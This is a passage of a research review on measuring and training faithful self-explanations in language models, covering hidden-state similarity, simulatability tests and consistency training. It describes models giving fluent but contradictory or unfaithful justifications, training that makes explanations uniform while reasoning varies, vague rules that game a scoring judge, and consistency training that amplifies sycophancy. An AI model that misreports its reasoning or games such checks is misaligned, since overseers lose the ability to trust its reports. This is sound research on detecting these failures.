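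The hidden state at the last token of the prompt is a natural one to compare, because it can draw on the whole prompt but on none of the response. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses this position to predict how models behave under different instructions. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) also records hidden states just before the response. It leaves out the embedding and final layers, because the embedding layer mainly reflects individual tokens and the choice of the next word strongly constrains the final layer.

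Hidden-state similarity can vary greatly with the position in the response where it is measured. *Right Makes Might* (2026) compared several solutions by Qwen3-4B to the same mathematics problem. Just before the final answer, the hidden states of correct solutions were more similar to one another than to those of wrong solutions. Within the answer itself, the similarities were all close to 1.

But for a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the end of the prompt may be too early to measure hidden states. Mendi and Bent trained probes to predict the model's decision from its hidden states, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to answer directly, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997. For the version that reasons first, it scored 0.664, hardly better than a classifier that used only the words of the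 prompt, which scored 0.631. The probe score stayed near 0.664 through three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 only at the end.

When a model reasons in text before deciding, the hidden states that reflect its decision also contain information about the reasoning text. If that text is the explanation under test, researchers can't find a position where the hidden state reflects the decision but not the explanation. They could instead record the hidden state after the reasoning and ask for a separate explanation later, but the model might then just summarise what it had written.

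Shared topic is another problem. In an invented example, a model rejects two loan applications, A and B, and two applications to rent a flat, C and D. It rejects A and C because of low income, and B and D because of a short credit history. It explains A and B correctly but swaps the reasons for C and D. If topic has the largest effect on both distances, the ranks might be as follows.

| Pair | Topic | Hidden-state rank | Explanation rank | d² |
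|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | Same | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CD | Same | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| AC | Different | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| BD | Different | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| AD | Different | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| BC | Different | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so

ρ = 1 − (6 · 20) / 210 = 0.43

This is about as high as the best dataset consistency in the 2020 study by Atanasova and colleagues, even though half of the explanations are wrong. The error is visible in the four pairs with different topics, where ρ is −1. A test on free text should therefore report ρ separately for same-topic and different-topic pairs.

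*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reduces the influence of topic by averaging similarities over many questions. That works for comparing instructions, but a consistency test compares the questions themselves, so it would have to average over several versions of each question. Cai and colleagues used a different control when looking for a representation of housing attitudes, checking whether hidden states tracked a project's distance from home more closely than in control prompts with the same literal distances.

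Random sampling adds noise that gradient attributions don't have. Given the same prompt twice, a model computes practically the same hidden state at the prompt's last token but can write two different explanations. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) sampled five explanations per answer and compared the attributions for each explanation with those for the answer. In one example, the rank correlation was 0.25 for the best explanation and 0.08 for the worst. Sampling several explanations per input and averaging their distances would reduce this noise.

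### Studies that compare hidden states with stated reasons

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here computes this rank correlation for written explanations. *From Associations to Activations* comes close, but it uses single words. It compared word similarities in the hidden states of eight models with word similarities derived from the models' behaviour. Similarities derived from forced choices between words matched those in the hidden states substantially better than similarities derived from free associations did. Free text may likewise be a noisier measure of a model's representations than constrained answers are.

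Mendi and Bent compared hidden states with full written reasons. In their data, each conversation had a known reason for speaking up, such as a factual error. They trained a probe on cases where the model had stated the known reason, then applied the probe to cases where the model had stated a different one. The table shows how often the probe's output in these cases matched the known reason and how often it matched the stated one.

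| Model | Position | Known reason | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before reasoning | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| Original | After reasoning | 20.2% | 40.4% |
| Trained for accuracy | Before reasoning | 20.2% | 51.2% |
| Trained for accuracy | After reasoning | 14.3% | 51.2% |

For the original model, the hidden states matched the stated reason more often only after the model had written it. Mendi and Bent suggest that models form their stated reasons while writing, and that the match at the end may simply reflect the text. They report that the match largely disappears before reasoning in every model they tested. This overstates the result for the model trained for accuracy, whose figure is 51.2% at both positions. Each row covers fewer than 90 cases, and neither of this model's differences between known and stated reasons was statistically significant.

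In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) found a closer match between internal activity and written solutions. They had eight models solve 3,800 problems each, then ran every solution through the model again and recorded the average size of its activations and a gradient-based measure of their importance. They grouped the solutions by these measurements, without using topic labels. Two language models used as judges identified a shared approach, such as checking every case, in 77% to 82% of the groups, compared with 6% to 11% of control sets made up of solutions from other groups.

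In a second test, Goudarzi and colleagues asked models for different approaches to the same problem, and also paraphrased the problem. A model passed if different approaches fell in different groups for at least half of the problems and at least 70% of paraphrases stayed in the original's group. The first condition is easy to meet, because random assignment to five equal groups would separate two approaches 80% of the time. Random assignment would keep only 20% of paraphrases in the original's group, however. Changing the approach changed the group in seven of the eight models, while paraphrasing mostly did not.

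This is encouraging for hidden-state distance, since activations that depended only on topic would have failed. But Goudarzi and colleagues recorded the activations while the model processed its own solution. A solution that checks every case reads differently from one that solves an equation, and the activations may reflect the text rather than whatever led the model to write it.

Another way to compare explanations with hidden states is to score one explanation at a time. *NeuroFaith* (2025) takes the concepts that an explanation mentions and calculates the share that a probe can find in the hidden states, or the share that influence the prediction. The two shares can differ because a model may represent a concept without using it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared three correlational measures of faithfulness for written reasoning with a causal one. Across five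 models and three sets of questions, the average Spearman correlation between the two kinds of measure was only 0.00 to 0.22.

Even causal tests need careful controls. Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the hidden states that represented the option named by the expert, and changed the hidden states along it while the model explained its answer. In the model with the largest effect, this change had more effect than one along a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled option labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had named.

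### Predicting answers to nearby questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed a test called counterfactual simulatability, in which someone reads a model's answer and explanation, then predicts the model's answers to related questions. If the explanation describes how the model decides, the predictions should be correct. The test doesn't require hidden states or a measure of distance between texts.

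Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that this measures a reader's accuracy only when the reader has the explanation, so it doesn't show how much the explanation helped. They also object to some of the related questions, which a language model wrote. In one case, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't mention what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which a reader would need to know to predict the answer.

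Mayne and colleagues took their questions from seven existing datasets, covering topics such as heart disease, employees who quit and moral dilemmas. Each related question is another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Five language models predicted the answer to it, first without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

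NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An improvement from 70% to 80% gives 0.33, because it removes a third of the errors. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of questions. Every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. So even the most helpful explanations left almost two-thirds of the prediction errors in place. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but proprietary models showed no clear trend.

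Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less than the model's own, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The result suggests that self-explanations contain information specific to the model. But two models can give the same answer for one patient and still weigh age and cholesterol differently, so the other model's explanation may help less because it describes different tendencies. The model could also have learned to describe its own tendencies without access to the computation behind this particular answer.

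The explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. In one such case, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

An explanation can also help predict a model's answers without being faithful to its mechanism. At the chosen delay, one description would predict the recurrent network and the chain built by He and colleagues equally well, even though their mechanisms differ. A hesitant explanation could also help, simply because the predictor could infer from its tone that a small change might flip the answer.

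The timing of the explanation seems to matter. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), explanations written after the answer improved predictions modestly, while step-by-step reasoning improved them most. This may be because the reasoning shaped the answer, or just because it contains more detail.

A stricter test changes one detail and checks whether the explanation mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which adding the word "secretly" makes a model reinterpret a colleague's generous act as an attempt to take credit. If the answer flips, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. (Training can improve results on related tests, as Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) found in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*.)

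Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models paired questions and found cases where the two answers contradicted each other, although each came with a fluent justification. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, citing different facts each time. Each justification could look sound on its own, but if the real cause was a tendency to say yes, that cause would be missing from both.

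Contradictions are strong evidence because identifying them doesn't require judging which reasons are similar. But the test can't detect an unfaithful explanation when the two answers are compatible. Mayne and colleagues also argue that tests based on reasoning errors will have less to measure as models improve.

### Inputs that only look similar to people

All of these tests depend on choosing related inputs, and Herrewijnen and colleagues question whether people can choose them for language models. They cite findings that models are sensitive to spacing, capital letters and punctuation, so removing a comma can change the answer. Even adding "Please answer this question" can make a model less accurate. They conclude that the prediction assumption doesn't hold for language models, and that tests of faithfulness should measure this sensitivity separately.

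The sensitivity doesn't prove the assumption false. If removing a comma changes the answer, the assumption implies that the reasoning changed too, and it may have. In practice, though, a tester can't tell from two prompts alone whether the model will process them alike.

One reply is that this is a reason to define similarity by hidden states, as Atanasova and colleagues did. *TokDrift* (2025) gives this some support. The study changed only the spacing or the names in computer code, which preserves what the code does but splits it into different tokens. The cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after the change was almost 0 at the first layer, then rose and levelled off in the middle layers. Comparing the texts would not have shown that the two versions become more alike inside the model.

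But the reply doesn't specify which layer to use, and the choice matters because the same two versions are different at the first layer and similar in the middle layers. Outsiders also can't compute hidden-state distances for models such as GPT-5.2. Mayne and colleagues could test that model because they needed only its answers and explanations.

Two models can have similar hidden states and still give different answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used CKA to compare the hidden states of 14 language models on 800 problems. Similarity between two models averaged 0.951 on problems where they gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same one. Untrained networks were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The study compared models rather than inputs, and it looked at their answers, not their written explanations.

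Defining similarity by hidden states may not satisfy users. Suppose a model approves a loan application, then rejects it after the applicant removes a comma, and gives a different reason each time. If the hidden states also changed a lot, a consistency test based on them would count the change of reason in the explanations' favour. The applicant could still reasonably complain, because the model shouldn't decide loans by punctuation.

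## Training models to explain similar inputs alike

If removing a comma changes a model's decision and its reason, developers could train the model to ignore the comma. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues made dataset consistency a training goal. They had introduced it as a test a year earlier.

### Penalising changes in sentence scores

The model is a version of BERT that predicts a label for a document and selects the sentences that justify it. It gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, computed from the final hidden state of a marker in front of that sentence. The model also uses these scores to predict the label. It learns from human rationales, which are sentences that people have marked as the reasons for the correct label.

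In the first of the three tasks, FEVER, the model decides whether a document supports or refutes a claim. In MultiRC, it decides whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct, and in Movies, whether a long film review is positive or negative.

To train for consistency, Atanasova and colleagues masked K random words in each input, ran the model again, and added a penalty to the training loss:

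L = |p − p′|

where p stands for the sentence scores for the original text and p′ for those for the masked copy. K was 10 for FEVER and MultiRC, whose documents average just over 300 words, and 1 for Movies, whose reviews average 774. (The paper lists only 2, 5 and 10 as the values tried, so the 1 may be a misprint.)

This loss doesn't include hidden-state distance, so a text and its lightly masked copy count as similar however differently the model processes them. If the mask covers the "not" in "not worth seeing", the explanation may need to change, but the loss penalises the change anyway. Atanasova and colleagues chose the absolute difference over the squared one partly to limit this problem. A change of 0.9 adds nine times as much to the loss as a change of 0.1, but would add 81 times as much if the differences were squared.

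The table compares results without and with the consistency loss. Explanation F1 measures agreement with the human rationales.

| | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in explanation after masking | 3.68 → 2.56 | 7.83 → 3.01 | 2.34 → 1.72 |
| Explanation F1 | 93.9 → 94.4 | 78.3 → 79.4 | 73.8 → 74.0 |
| Label F1 | 89.3 → 89.7 | 71.0 → 71.7 | 87.4 → 90.0 |
| Explanation F1, trained without human rationales | 56.1 → 46.9 | 34.8 → 38.1 | 50.0 → 63.8 |

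The explanations became steadier on all three tasks, most of all on MultiRC, where the change after masking fell by 62%. Atanasova and colleagues treat this as a control because they trained the model for it. The model's confidence in its label also became steadier, with the average change on MultiRC falling from 0.09 to 0.05. Steadier sentence scores alone could have caused this, because the label depends on them.

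The gains in agreement with people are small. The paper's text reports that the consistency loss raises explanation F1 by up to 2.5 points, but the largest gain in its table is 1.1. Label F1 on Movies rose by 2.6 points, or about five more correctly classified reviews in a test set of 200.

Without human rationales, the loss made explanations much worse on FEVER and much better on Movies. The gain on MultiRC was smaller than the variation between training runs. The loss rewards stable scores but doesn't indicate which sentences matter, so a constant explanation would again score perfectly.

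### Fine-tuning on consistent answers

In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to written explanations, using LLaMA-2 13B, a small model by today's standards. They measured consistency by counterfactual simulatability, with another language model predicting the answers to related questions.

The training data started from pairs of a question and an explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly". GPT-4 wrote a follow-up question that the explanation would answer, such as "Can penguins fly?", and Claude 2 answered it in line with the explanation. In this example from the paper, the new training answer is that penguins can fly, which is consistent with the explanation but false.

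Fine-tuning on such data raised average consistency from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used for training and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. Average accuracy on those seven rose from 66.5% to 68.8%, though accuracy fell on three of them. In Chen and colleagues' table, consistency improved on every dataset for both related and reworded questions, except for a fall from 73.9% to 72.3% on reworded questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They nonetheless report an improvement in every case.

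The result was less favourable when LLaMA-2 generated its own training data. On the one dataset tested this way, consistency rose by 4.4% in relative terms while accuracy fell by 5.4%.

Consistency can rise because the model's explanations improve or because its answers change to fit them. One question was whether the film *Age of Ultron* came after *Winter Soldier*. The model cited the same release years, 2014 and 2015, to explain its answer before and after fine-tuning. The consistency score still rose from 0.06 to 0.95, because the fine-tuned model answered the related questions differently.

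### Rewarding accurate self-descriptions

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, separate these two routes. Their method asks a model to describe how it handles a kind of request and, in a separate context, gives it an actual request of that kind. A scoring function φ rates how well the description fits the behaviour, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The loss is

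L = λ · L(behaviour) + (1 − λ) · L(explanation)

With λ = 0, training changes only the descriptions, and with λ = 1 only the behaviour.

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned to generate sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 50 coins, it also learned to state that probability. For the other 50, it saw only the flips. Self-CTRL then trained it to describe 40 of these, leaving ten for testing. If the model had generated h heads and t tails, a stated probability p earned the reward

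φ = (h · ln p + t · ln(1 − p)) / (h + t)

For 90 heads and 10 tails, the reward is −0.33 if the model outputs 0.9 and −0.69 if it outputs 0.5, so giving every coin the same description lowers the reward.

On the ten test coins, the R² between the model's stated probabilities and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that stated the same probability for every coin would score 0 at best. Ten coins is a small test, but the result is close to the 0.62 scored by a model that had learned the true probabilities of the 40 training coins directly.

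The second experiment used 756 requests that test a model's safety rules. The model wrote a two- or three-sentence rule for each category of request, such as requests involving personal data. Eight copies of the model, prompted with conflicting ethical outlooks, judged whether the original model's responses followed the rule. To test the rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the rule.

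Explanation training raised the normalised simulatability gain, the measure Mayne and colleagues use, from −0.09 to 0.81. Gemini was right about 73% of the time without the rule, so a gain of 0.81 means it was right about 95% of the time with it. Behaviour training left the rules unhelpful, with a gain of −0.29, but reduced the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15% to 0.5%. Training both at once gave a gain of 0.66 and an attack success rate of 3.5%.

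Pres and colleagues used a single random seed for all of these runs. Mendi and Bent warn that comparing reinforcement learning rewards using single runs can be misleading, so the smaller differences may be unreliable.

### Uniform explanations, varied reasoning

The main objection to this kind of training is that a model can learn to give more uniform explanations while its reasoning varies as much as before. Here is an invented example with three pairs of inputs.

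| Pair | Hidden-state distance | Explanation distance before training | Explanation distance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.02 |

Training reduces the average explanation distance from 0.4 to 0.02. But Spearman's ρ between hidden-state distance and explanation distance falls from 1 to −0.5, because the explanations no longer reflect which inputs the model processes differently. Once a model has been trained to give similar explanations, their similarity is no longer evidence that they are faithful.

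In this example, ρ reveals the problem because training targeted something else. Adding ρ to the loss would weaken it as a test too, because the model could learn to spread its hidden states along directions that don't affect the output, until the distances between them matched those between the explanations.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) found this kind of evasion with a related training goal in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained sentiment classifiers to produce attributions that matched words people had highlighted. The table shows how well several attribution methods matched the highlights, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Attention rollout combines attention weights from all layers, and DecompX also tracks each token's contribution through the whole network.

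| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Trained on last-layer attention | Trained strictly on attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input times gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

After training on last-layer attention, the classifier appeared to rely on the highlighted words when judged by that method, but the other three methods gave almost the same results as before. Training had changed the layer used in the loss but left most of the computation below it unchanged.

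For the last column, Ferreira and colleagues required the loss to be close to its minimum and used a method that covers every layer. The results of all four methods then changed, so the classifier probably came to rely more on the highlighted words. Its F1 on the test set also fell from 94.4 to 91.1.

This suggests checking consistency training by comparing explanations from a method that the loss didn't use. If sentence scores for a text and its masked copy become more alike, but occlusion still shows that the model relies on different sentences, the training has only changed the scores. Neither the 2021 study nor the two studies on written explanations included this check.

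### What the studies checked

Atanasova and colleagues tested whether the selected sentences were enough to reproduce the label, but they report this only for a model trained with a separate faithfulness loss. Their closest check on the consistency loss was to withhold the document and give the model only the claim (FEVER) or the question and answer (MultiRC). On MultiRC, label F1 fell from 59.4 without the loss to 54.5 with it, which they interpret as greater reliance on the document. On FEVER, F1 fell from 75.6 to 68.2, but accuracy barely changed (75.7% and 75.6%), so the consistency-trained model still labeled about as many claims correctly without the evidence.

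Chen and colleagues distinguish consistency from faithfulness and measure only consistency. They leave the effect of fine-tuning on the model's internal representations to future work.

In Pres and colleagues' safety experiment, models often ended up stating the same general principles for every category, such as "be safe", which nearly any response can count as following. To prevent this, the researchers asked for specific criteria, made the categories more distinct, and used judges who would interpret a vague rule differently.

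These measures made the rules more specific, but not always more informative. One request was to look through university applications for signs that minority candidates might struggle with the university's "traditional values". The original model had a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to help, and its consistency score was 0. After explanation training, the model still engaged with the request, but its rule now prohibited things like recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures, and it got a perfect score of 1. The judges accepted this rule even though they were told to reject rules that were irrelevant to the request.

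Such a rule may predict behaviour well without explaining why the model helped with the applications. If the model complies with nearly all borderline requests, Gemini will predict correctly nearly every time from a rule that forbids only extreme requests. The same training brought little improvement on Qwen3-8B, which rarely refused anything in the training data, because vague and specific rules fitted its behaviour equally well.

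In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend combining any consistency goal with a second goal based on correct answers or other rewards, to rule out trivial solutions. They also cite evidence that consistency training can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

Models can also be trained on explanations derived from their response to each input, so the explanations can differ between inputs. Doi and colleagues used occlusion to find the word that most influenced each prediction, then trained Tulu-2, a language model based on Llama 2, to name that word. On tweets, the share of cases where removing the named word changed the prediction rose from 12% to 30% for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 14% to 25.5% for the 13-billion-parameter version. On news articles, it fell from 24.8% to 19.9% for the smaller model. This test also measures only behaviour, and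 it resembles the occlusion method used to produce the training data.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internals. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. The training explanations described the model's original behaviour. A second term in the loss kept its behaviour close to the original, but some answers still changed. Where the original and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time.

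Guo and colleagues scored "would change" and "would not change" separately to rule out uniform explanations. F1 was above 88% for both, whereas a model that always gave the same explanation would score 0 on one. They then copied hidden states between prompts, one layer and token at a time, and measured how much each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 for a model trained without the second term.

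Some correlation is likely in any case, because the model processes the same question and hint for both tasks. The higher figure is still good evidence that the answer and the explanation came to depend on the same hidden states, although Guo and colleagues call their account of the mechanism incomplete. They also say the method fails when a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever role the user claims to have. The correct explanation is then almost always that the role makes no difference, and the model learns to repeat it.
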